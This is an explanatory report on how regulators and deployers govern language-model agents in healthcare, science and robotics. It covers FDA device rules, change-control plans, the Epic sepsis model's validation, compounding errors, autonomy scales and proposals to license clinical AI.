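# Governing autonomous language-model agents in healthcare, science and robotics

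## Agents that act, and how they differ from static models

A language-model agent is a software system that works towards a goal over several steps. It chooses an action, carries it out through other software or a machine, and uses the result to choose the next action. Its core is a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. The model alone can only write, but an agent can also open a patient's record, send an order to a pharmacy or start a robot that pipettes liquids.

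Regulators wrote most rules for AI in medicine before agents existed, with static models in mind. A static model has a fixed task and fixed weights (the numbers in the network that are set during training). It returns an output, such as a risk score, and takes no action itself. A typical static model marks a suspected collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and a person then looks at the mark and decides what to do.

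The developer builds an agent, and the deployer, which may be a hospital, a laboratory or a firm, puts it to use. Often neither of them made the foundation model at the agent's core, a general-purpose language model on which many different products run.

People use the word "agent" loosely. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, reserve it for systems that pursue a clinical or health-management objective with some autonomy, and that may call outside tools, keep a memory and work through several steps before making a recommendation or acting. Only 12 of the 58 sources in their systematic review, which covered 2020 to mid-2025, dealt with such systems. The rest concerned chatbots, robots, decision-support tools and general policy. Much of the writing on medical agents therefore rests on experience with other kinds of systems.

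### One request, step by step

*Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* (Kantor, 2026) separates the model from the harness, the ordinary software around it. The harness assembles the text the model receives, runs the tools, enforces permissions and keeps the log. A tool is any software or instrument the agent can call. The model can use a pharmacy system, for example, only by writing a request, which the harness carries out or refuses.

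In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a patient who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, writes to a clinic to ask for another three months' supply. The harness assembles a text containing the patient's message, a list of the available tools, and the clinic's standing instructions on which drugs the agent may renew, how recent the blood tests must be, and when a clinician must take over. The model responds with a structured request to open the patient's medication list. The harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the query, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again.

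That cycle is the agent loop. On the next pass, the model requests the latest kidney and potassium results, because lisinopril can disturb both. The results are normal but seven months old. The model then sends the patient a question about side effects, and the patient does not reply until Tuesday. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness keeps the state of the case in a database until the reply arrives. This stored record is the agent's memory, and the harness adds it back to the model's input text along with the reply.

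The patient mentions a dry cough, which either lisinopril or a cold can cause. The model could ask another question, renew the drug anyway, or hand the case to a clinician (escalation). Suppose it asks, learns that the whole family has a cold, and sends the renewal to the pharmacy. The pharmacy system returns a confirmation, the model writes a note for the record and a message to the patient, and the loop ends.

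The whole task, a small one by the standards of the field, took perhaps eight calls to the model. The patient saw three messages, and depending on how the clinic set up the system, clinicians may have seen nothing. Kantor points out that a chatbot's answer comes from one call, whereas an agent's final output may rest on dozens, hundreds or thousands of calls whose content the user often never sees.

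### How regulators govern a static model

Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026) explain in *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* that almost every legal system treats software with a medical purpose as a medical device. Device law works best when that purpose is narrow. One of their examples is the Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index, which predicts low blood pressure from the pressure waveform in a patient's artery. It has one kind of input and one output, and its manufacturer makes one testable claim.

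The manufacturer tests the claim on a test set of patient records that have known outcomes and were not used to train the model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence. In the European Union and Britain, independent certifiers called notified bodies review it for all but the lowest-risk devices. The manufacturer usually locks the tested version, so every hospital runs the same model until the next update. A clinician reads the output and decides. American law relies so heavily on this last safeguard that it exempts some software from device regulation if the software supports a doctor's decision without overriding it and meets certain other criteria.

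Locking has an obvious cost, since medicine changes and more data arrive. A significant change to an authorised device would ordinarily require a new submission to the FDA. The agency's answer is the predetermined change control plan, or PCCP, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in advance and the FDA approves them together with the device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan contain:

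- a description of each planned modification;
- a protocol for developing, validating and introducing it;
- an assessment of its benefits and risks, alone and in combination with the others.

The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier version of the text, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers in real time after the patient has received an imaging drug. The system's plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for speed if sensitivity (the share of real lesions it finds) and specificity (the share of harmless tissue it correctly passes over) stay above preset levels. Retraining makes the system 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, so the manufacturer may release the update without going back to the FDA. If the manufacturer later wants to use the system with a different dose of the drug, it needs a new submission, because the plan does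 not mention doses and the change could affect safety.

Real devices use the mechanism too. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a device for diagnosing a scarring disease of the lungs. The update had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original. Plans are optional and still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. The EU's device regulation has no explicit equivalent, but the EU's AI Act contains a similar idea for systems that keep learning.

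### The Epic Sepsis Model

Testing a model before release does not establish how it will perform in a particular hospital. The best-known example is a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of patient-record software, released the model in 2018. It calculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

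In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre. They found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. At the alert threshold the team studied, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Perhaps the most damaging result is that the patients for whom a warning is worth having, those whom the model flagged and clinicians had failed to treat promptly, made up only 7% of patients with sepsis.

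Epic's accuracy claim reflected how the company defined sepsis, not a miscalculation. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model had in effect learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The weak result was not unique to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies and arrived at 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

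The second version of Epic's sepsis model is much better but still needs local checking. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own records. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold without testing it on its own patients could miss far more sepsis than it expected.

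These problems arose with a model that does only one task. The Michigan researchers could compare its stored scores with the diagnoses in patients' charts, and a doctor decided whether to act on each alert. With an agent, there may be no stored score to check against a diagnosis, and no doctor to review its decisions before they affect a patient.

### What changes when the software acts

The table sets out six differences, with examples from prescription renewal.

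| Difference | Example | What it adds to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Actions replace outputs | A static model warns of a drug interaction; an agent sends the order. | Limits on what the software may do, besides tests of its accuracy |
| Tasks are open-ended | A patient brings up a cough that no test case included. | Tests of whole conversations, and rules for escalation |
| Errors compound | An agent reads 5 mg as 50 mg and copies the figure into the order, the note and the message. | Checks between steps |
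| Effects may be irreversible | The patient takes the wrong tablet before anyone notices. | Checks before the action |
| Components change without the deployer | A supplier replaces the foundation model overnight. | Notice of changes, and fresh tests |
| No person may see the step | An agent dismisses an old allergy entry as a duplicate. | Logs that somebody reads |

An example in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) illustrates the first of these differences. A sepsis algorithm recommends fluids and an antibiotic for a patient with kidney failure, for whom that treatment could be fatal. A clinician who knows about the kidney failure ignores the advice. An agent with authority to place the order might lack that information and could order the treatment.

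Intended use is hard to define for a system that performs open-ended tasks. Freyer and colleagues think current law suits narrow devices, but they doubt it is adequate for a system that coordinates other AI systems across a whole intensive care unit, because the system's behaviour depends on how all the parts work together. A regulator can therefore certify each part and still know rather little about how the whole system will behave.

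Irreversibility is partly a software problem. Programmers commonly handle a crash by restoring a saved state and restarting. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that restoring an agent does not undo its effects on the outside world, and that the agent can then repeat actions it had already completed, including payments. Ordinary systems detect a repeated request by its identifier, but an agent's model generates the request again, perhaps in a different form, so the identifier may not match. In the renewal case, the patient could end up with two prescriptions.

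A lawyer interviewed by Managed Healthcare Executive worries that an agent approved in January might operate quite differently by July because it has refined itself. The worry is reasonable, and performance can also shift without any learning when developers alter the foundation model, the prompts, the document retrieval or the guardrails (HLTH, 2026). A PCCP helps with changes that the manufacturer has foreseen and can test, but much less with changes that a supplier makes on its own schedule.

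The FDA is considering this problem but has not yet resolved it. In August 2026 the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it expressly says is not guidance or policy. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's position is that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whoever made the foundation model. The agency also asked for suggestions, such as contract terms and technical controls, for detecting and responding to a supplier's updates. It proposed no separate framework for agents.

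### Fifty steps at 99%

Compounding errors lend themselves to a simple calculation. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and that the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the result of another. The chance that all *n* steps succeed is then

*P*(all succeed) = *p*ⁿ

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, its chance of completing a 50-step task without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

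*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns (2025)* calculates the longest task that an agent can complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, this length is ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, where *p* is the probability of completing each step correctly. The length is about 69 steps if *p* is 99% and 693 if it is 99.9%. This gain of 0.9 percentage points lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long, so a modest improvement in a model can greatly affect its performance on long tasks.

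The 60% figure is a simplified calculation, not a forecast. *The Horizon Gap (2026)*, a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent compounding as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Accuracy may change as a task goes on, and errors tend to cluster. If nine renewals in ten are easy, with 99.9% reliability per step, and one in ten is hard, with 90.9%, the average is still 99%. Over 50 steps, the agent then completes about 86% of all cases without error, rather than 60%, but fewer than 1% of the hard ones. This may well be worse for a hospital, because the failures are concentrated in one group of patients.

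There is experimental evidence that an agent's successes on the subtasks of a job are not independent. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs of up to 20 linked subtasks, which agents carried out by sending requests to simulated web APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. Jobs with 20 subtasks succeeded 33 percentage points more often than the success rates of the separate subtasks would predict if they were independent. Part of that gap probably comes from the benchmark's design. The links between subtasks are sparse, and an efficient run can finish with fewer calls than there are subtasks, so a 20-subtask job does not really require 20 successes in a row. Longer jobs still went worse. Models passed 93% of individual subtasks and 74% of the 20-subtask jobs, even after the researchers excluded groups of jobs that no model had passed.

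An agent is also more likely to succeed if its errors can be repaired. If it catches and repairs half of them before they do harm, the effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of a good result after 50 steps rises from 60% to 78%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 95%. Recovery requires somebody or something to notice the error while it can still be undone.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough to recover in only 35 of the 95 runs. Because the sample contains no successful runs, it cannot show how often agents do recover.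 The results do suggest that an agent may continue despite having evidence of an error, so a deployer who relies on self-correction ought to measure it first.

### Where agents are in use

In healthcare, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, although a pilot in Utah lets an agent renew prescriptions. In laboratories, researchers use agents to choose experiments and run them on robotic instruments. In robotics, developers have begun to direct machines with language models. The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, but that figure covers medical robots in general and does not show how many use a language model.

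## Deciding how much an agent may do on its own

A clinic might let the prescription-renewal agent read records, question patients and write notes unattended, but still want a doctor to approve each order. A deployer therefore has to set a separate autonomy level (how much an agent may do without a person's approval) for each of the agent's functions.

How much an agent may do on its own should depend mainly on how bad a wrong output could be and whether anyone could stop the error before it did harm. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper organises its risk framework around two similar questions.

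### The FDA's two axes

In the paper, the FDA places each function of a generative AI device on a grid. The activity axis describes how independently the function acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, lists four levels:

- non-directive information, such as a cardiovascular risk score;
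- action-directing information, such as a message urging a patient to seek emergency care;
- action under a clinician's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

The consequence axis measures the harm that could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk is highest when a function is fully autonomous and could do severe harm.

Two of the paper's examples involve the same activity but differ in its consequences. Without anyone's approval, an agent could prescribe antibiotics for confirmed strep throat or start a thrombolytic order set (a standard bundle of orders for a clot-dissolving drug) for a stroke. The FDA ranks the antibiotics lower. An unnecessary antibiotic usually does little harm, although a few people have dangerous allergies. A thrombolytic can kill a patient whose stroke was caused by a bleed rather than a clot.

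Functions that only give information can also rank high on the grid. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, but advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department ranks high. So does advice on adjusting basal insulin, the long-acting background dose that many people with diabetes inject. A hospital that classified agents only by whether they advise or act would therefore rank the insulin adviser too low.

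The FDA's paper is not binding, because it is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA says the paper also sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington estimates that formal policy may be months or years away. The agency's earlier work on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later. A deployer can use the grid now to organise its own decisions, but cannot cite the grid as a standard it has met.

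### What moves a function up the grid

The grid resembles the method in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Lenz (2026) draws this comparison in *Regulating a Moving Target* and explains that activity can stand in for probability because, as a function becomes more autonomous, oversight falls and a wrong output is more likely to do harm.

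A simple formula separates the parts. The expected harm from a function is

*H* = *n* × *e* × *m* × *s*

where *n* is the number of times the function runs, *e* the share of its outputs that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong outputs that nobody stops, and *s* the average harm from each. Suppose that one output in 100 is wrong and that a supervising clinician catches four errors in five. Then two wrong outputs in every 1,000 reach patients. Without the clinician, ten do.

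The activity axis mostly reflects *m*, and the consequence axis mostly reflects *s*. Neither measures *e*, so a careless agent and an excellent one can occupy the same cell, and a low position on the grid is not evidence that an agent does its job well. This design is defensible because the FDA is considering whether a function's position should determine how much testing and monitoring it needs, and the testing would then estimate *e*.

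Functions that patients use directly may rank as higher risk than the same functions used by clinicians, because patients may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong output (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). For example, a pharmacist will probably query a tenfold dosing error, but a patient given the same figure has little reason to. The FDA raises a similar question about generalists who use a tool in a specialist's field.

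Even a specialist cannot check the output of some software functions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions measurement, signal processing and laboratory diagnostics as examples. A doctor can disagree with a recommendation to stop lisinopril, but cannot tell by looking at a potassium result whether the software calculated it correctly.

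An agent can send too few patients for more care, or too many. If it reassures everybody, it will miss heart attacks. Sending everybody to the emergency department as a precaution causes unnecessary treatment and anxiety, takes up staff time, and eventually leads patients to ignore the agent's advice. The FDA is considering both kinds of error.

Hall Render explains that an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal and action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" does not necessarily make it less directive.

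This makes conversations hard to classify. A patient might ask an agent what basal insulin does and receive a textbook answer. The patient then enters a week of morning glucose readings, and the agent observes that they are above the usual target. The patient asks what other people do about that, and the agent replies that people with similar readings often increase their dose by two units. The patient now has a specific dose change to act on, although the agent never gave an instruction. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the same general pattern, in which a tool starts by giving information and becomes more directive as the conversation continues.

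According to Innolitics, the FDA's answer is to assess how conversations could realistically unfold. A cautious deployer would rate the function at the most directive point an ordinary conversation is likely to reach, which in the insulin conversation is much more directive than the textbook answer. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on developers to judge which conversations are likely, when nobody can list every conversation in advance and developers have an incentive to imagine tame ones.

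### Scales for laboratories and care robots

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) grades the autonomy of systems that do research from 0 to 5, according to how much people intervene. At level 0, the software performs only the calculations people request. At level 3, it selects and runs experiments, analyses the results and updates its model, but people have fixed the question and the available actions. Most self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robotic instruments carry them out, would be at this level. A level 4 system forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad field, and a level 5 system decides which scientific problems deserve attention.

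In *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027) classified 93 published systems for care at home, 16 of them robots, on a scale from A0 to A3. They devised the scale to describe the literature, not as a rule for deployers. At A0 a system senses, predicts or passes on data. At A1 it analyses, alerts or recommends. At A2 it prepares or triggers an action that needs a person's authorisation or supervision. At A3 it acts within set rules without immediate confirmation.

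The three scales line up only roughly:

| What the system does | FDA activity axis | AI scientists | Care robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns data or an analysis | Non-directive information | 0 or 1 | A0 or A1 |
| Recommends an action | Action-directing information | 2 | A1 |
| Acts with a person's approval or supervision | Supervised action | 2 | A2 |
| Acts unattended within fixed bounds | Autonomous action | 3 | A3 |
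| Sets some of its own goals | No separate level | 4 or 5 | No separate level |

The clinical scale has a gap at the bottom row. If a renewal agent decided, unasked, to review the patient's other drugs and stop one, this would count as autonomous action on the activity axis, just as an unattended renewal does. King's scale at least distinguishes an agent that pursues a goal people have set from one that chooses its own goal.

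Autonomy is also distinct from sophistication, though the two are easy to confuse. Ragusa and colleagues classified a smart-home system called DOMUS as A3 because it operates domestic devices by itself, although it uses a formal description of the home rather than an advanced predictive model. Many systems with better prediction only display their results on a dashboard, so they count as A1. King wants developers to report autonomy separately from capability, reliability and risk, and to base the autonomy level on how people actually intervened, not on marketing claims. This is sound advice for hospitals too, because if nurses quietly correct an "autonomous" agent ten times a day, its record shows only how it performs under supervision.

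The work on laboratories and robots adds three considerations to the FDA's grid, and reversibility is the most useful. King argues that an AI system's level of autonomy should depend on demonstrated performance, uncertainty, reversibility and the consequences of error. A laboratory might let an AI system choose routine experiments but require human approval for hazardous or irreversible steps. Reversibility differs from severity. A dangerous drug order that waits in a pharmacy queue for four hours could do severe harm, but anyone who notices it can cancel it. The same order sent to an infusion pump takes effect at once. A deployer can sometimes make an action reversible by adding a delay, which takes less work than having a doctor approve everything.

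Scale, the *n* in the formula, is King's term for the number of hypotheses, agents, experiments and laboratories that a system coordinates, and a clinic can count patients in the same way. If an agent handles 20,000 renewals a year and harms one patient in 1,000, it harms 20 people, even though each renewal looks like a low-risk task. The errors may also be alike, because one agent can apply the same misreading of a rule to every patient on the same drug until somebody notices, whereas twenty doctors who misread the rule would tend to do so in different ways.

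An agent's errors can do more harm when it controls physical equipment. King observes that a false statement is undesirable, but a wrong command in a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard. In home care, a monitoring system that misjudges a patient might raise a false alarm, while a robot that makes the same mistake may move towards the patient or take hold of something.

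Robots in the home-care review also tended to have more autonomy. Ragusa and colleagues placed 9 of the 16 robots at A2 or A3, compared with 13 of the 77 other systems. Only four of the 93 systems had reached sustained use in practice, and all four were A1 systems without a robot. The numbers are small, and the researchers do not claim that autonomy held the others back. Still, a care home that wants an A2 or A3 robot will find no example in the review of one in sustained use.

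### Four functions on the grid

The table places four functions on the FDA's grid and adds what the grid omits. The placements are illustrative judgements, not the FDA's. Medical-device law does not cover the reagent order and may not cover a simple reminder, so for these two the grid is only an aid to thinking.

| Function | Activity | Consequence of an error | What the grid omits | Reasonable starting level |
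|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind a patient to take a blood-pressure tablet | Action-directing information | Usually limited | One fault can reach thousands of patients | Unattended, for listed drugs |
| Change a basal insulin dose | Autonomous action, if nobody approves it | Severe | Nobody can take back an injected dose | A clinician approves each change |
| Order a laboratory reagent | Autonomous action | Limited to severe, depending on the reagent | A correct order can still serve a harmful purpose | Unattended from an approved list, otherwise with approval |
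| Lift a patient from bed to chair with a robot | Supervised action | Severe | A fall may be over before anyone reacts | A caregiver starts each lift and stays beside the patient |

The reminder is the easiest of these functions to rank wrongly. "Your tablet is due at eight" is specific to one patient and meant to get them to take a drug, even though it looks like plain information. It ranks low because one missed or repeated lisinopril tablet seldom does serious harm. But a daily reminder to take methotrexate, which people with arthritis take once a week, could be fatal. The clinic should therefore define the function as reminders for a list of named drugs, and treat any addition to the list as a new decision.

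For the insulin dose, it helps to let the agent collect glucose readings, notice a pattern and draft a change unattended, then have a clinician approve or reject the change. This moves the function down one level of activity, from autonomous to supervised, but an error would be just as severe. How much safety the approval adds depends on how carefully the clinician reviews the draft.

The consequence axis measures harm from relying on an incorrect output, so it does not fit the reagent order well. Most mistakes in an order will be minor, such as the wrong grade of ethanol, and a laboratory can often cancel the order before the supplier ships. But an order can also be correct and still be placed by someone who intends to make a poison. King warns that a dual-use capability, meaning one with both beneficial and harmful uses, becomes dangerous when somebody connects it to procurement and a physical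 laboratory. Two orders placed a week apart may also be hazardous in combination even if each looks harmless. In medicine, the FDA is asking how chains of related actions should affect the oversight of an agent.

A clinician who reviews an insulin change may have hours to refuse it, but a caregiver who starts a robotic lift has perhaps half a second to react if the patient begins to slip. Pressing a stop button may also leave the patient hanging in the air. Ragusa and colleagues ask who can stop a robot or reverse an automated action. For a lift, the deployer needs to answer that question for every stage of the movement and know what the robot will do with the patient's weight after it stops.

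Reasonable people could disagree with several of these placements. When Ragusa and colleagues classified their 93 systems, two reviewers worked independently and resolved disagreements under a senior colleague's supervision. A hospital could do the same with its own functions with little effort, and it would learn from the disagreements which descriptions are too vague to use.

### Objections and requested changes

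Placing a function on the grid does not tell a developer what to do next. The developer of the insulin agent, for example, can establish that it belongs near the top right-hand corner and still not know which study to run. Covington points out that the FDA describes several testing methods but does not say how much scrutiny it would expect in each region of the grid. The agency also does not connect the grid to the three existing classes of medical device, Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). The grid also does not help determine whether a function is a medical device in the first place.

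The public response was divided. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and foundation-model providers, supports the two axes in principle. Its main complaint is that manufacturers and FDA reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them. The Chamber wants the FDA to work with industry, clinicians and standards bodies to develop objective criteria, with worked examples from different clinical fields.

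The Chamber also warns against abrupt boundaries. If a small difference in how a manufacturer describes a device leads to a much heavier burden, manufacturers will design to avoid the boundary rather than to reduce the risk. This worry is reasonable, but it conflicts with the request for objective criteria, since a clear criterion usually creates such a boundary. Worked examples may be the best compromise, because reviewers can reason from them without treating them as cut-offs.

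The Chamber asks the FDA to use the grid to guide risk management and evidence, but to keep it from becoming a new device classification system by default. Existing law would continue to determine a device's class and its route to market. This is nearly the opposite of what Covington's question might suggest. The lack of a link between the grid and the device classes leaves developers uncertain, but the Chamber, an important business group, would like to keep the two separate.

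The sharpest disagreement is over whether a function should be presumed riskier because a patient uses it. The Chamber says it should not, and contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is fair, and the FDA's framework can accommodate it, since the second tool is more directive and its errors are more dangerous.

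The Chamber's proposed remedy is less convincing. It would make the consequence axis reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. But the activity axis already separates supervised from autonomous action, so a manufacturer could claim credit for the same reviewer twice. The FDA's approach, as Innolitics describes it, has the reverse problem. It may move patient-facing functions up the consequence axis because patients cannot check an output, but their inability to check makes harm more likely, not more severe. It would be cleaner to count all error checking on the activity axis and keep the consequence axis for severity.

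Medical groups have put more weight on responsibility and human control. Provider organisations asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, which is compatible with the two-axis approach.

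The association had made a more pointed criticism in response to an earlier FDA paper on machine learning. According to the AMA's *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes*, it objected that the international risk table then in use did not reflect whether people could intervene in a fully autonomous system. The new activity axis partly meets that objection by giving autonomous action its own level. But a function can count as supervised even when the supervisor has no time to act, which may be true of the caregiver beside the lifting robot.

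## Who authorises a clinical agent to act

A clinic may decide that its renewal agent can safely send orders unattended, but the law must also allow it. In the United States, the federal government regulates medical products, and the FDA decides which ones companies may sell. The states regulate the practice of medicine, and their boards license the people who diagnose and prescribe. A static model falls under product regulation because a licensed person uses it and makes the decision. An agent that renews a prescription is also a product, but it does something a person would need a licence to do.

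Several routes to permission therefore compete, and an agent may need more than one of them.

| Route | What it examines | Who grants permission | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device authorisation | The product, for a stated use | The FDA | Recall, or withdrawal of the authorisation |
| EU device certification | The product and the manufacturer's quality system | A notified body, for all but the lowest-risk devices | Suspension or withdrawal of the certificate |
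| Clinical licence (proposed) | Examination results and supervised cases | A new federal office | Expiry, unless the office renews it |
| Regulatory sandbox | A company's plan for a limited trial | The agency that relaxes the rule | The end date, or early termination |
| State practice law | No individual product; the law allows or bars a kind of act | The legislature | A new law, or an injunction against a violator |

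### When software is a medical device in the United States

Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that the software must meet four criteria. In simplified form:

- it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals;
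- it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
- it supports a health professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations;
- the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

The last criterion is meant to ensure that the professional does not "rely primarily" on the software, a phrase the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes from the statute.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these criteria, and the most important change concerns the third. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer rather than a list of options. Under the new version, the FDA intends to exercise "enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software may still legally be a device, but the FDA will not apply the device requirements to it. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy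 Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the change "a bit confusing", because both versions state that software fails the criterion if it gives a specific treatment output or directive.

If guidelines leave only one reasonable antibiotic for a patient with several allergies, a program can now recommend it without adding others that no doctor would choose. This is sensible, but the manufacturer will usually be the first to judge that only one option is appropriate. The permission also depends on the FDA's enforcement discretion, which the agency can withdraw by changing its policy, without any finding against a particular product.

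Critics had wanted the agency to loosen its rules further. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that opponents of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan, researchers at the University of Maryland, worry that the agency now regulates too little. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026), they estimate that many generative tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories would probably have needed FDA sign-off before, and could now reach clinics without it.

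The exemption assumes that a clinician can review the software's output before it affects the patient, so it offers little help to an agent that acts. If an agent sends a renewal straight to the pharmacy, no professional receives a recommendation whose basis they could review. The FDA's page for the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), adds that the agency's device policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. An agent that talks to patients and then acts therefore falls outside the exemption for both reasons. If the same agent only drafts renewals for a doctor, its manufacturer has a better argument for exemption, at least when the doctor has time to check them. Freyer and colleagues point out that AI systems in intensive care often fail the American criteria because they give a specific diagnosis or support time-critical decisions.

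The FDA will not necessarily regulate an agent that fails to qualify for the exemption. According to Covington, the agency acknowledges in its August 2026 discussion paper that some agentic systems may be devices and others may not, depending on what they do, but it does not explain which features determine this. An agent that books appointments is presumably not a device. An agent that renews stable prescriptions is harder to classify, because renewal can be described as treatment, paperwork or the practice of medicine, and each description suggests a different regulator.

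The FDA has neither claimed nor disclaimed authority over agents that practise medicine. Lenz thinks the paper's ideas for design and premarket review fit existing processes, while its ideas for control after release may need new powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some other lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. No regulated generative device is on the American market, so no decided application can serve as precedent.

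Even a clear law protects patients only if somebody enforces it. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, examined a blood-pressure app with an estimated five million downloads and a chatbot called "AI Doctor". When they told the chatbot about chest pain, breathlessness and nausea after a long-haul flight, which could mean a blood clot in the lungs, it suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. The chatbot could not order tests or treatment, but it still qualified as a medical device because of its claimed medical purpose, and no regulator had approved it.

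### Licensing an agent like a clinician

Some physicians and health-policy researchers think device law is the wrong model for software that does a clinician's work. Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025 that regulators license and supervise generative AI as they do human clinicians. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed the approach in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (*JAMA*, April 2026). They consider it especially important for systems that set their own goals, plan the steps and carry them out without human supervision.

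Bergman described the procedure to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute, using the example of an agent in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The agent would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialty examinations. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, as a trainee doctor does, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it performed adequately over a set number of patients, it would receive a licence for a defined scope of work in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps, but not prescribing without a clinician. The licence would last one or two years, with continuous monitoring.

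Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services to grant these licences. Developers' fees would fund it. Specialty boards and the bodies that accredit hospitals and medical training would help set the benchmarks. The office's certification would bind the states. The proposal would leave the states their rules on scope of practice, supervision, enforcement, transparency and insurance coverage, but would discourage them from certifying clinical competence themselves.

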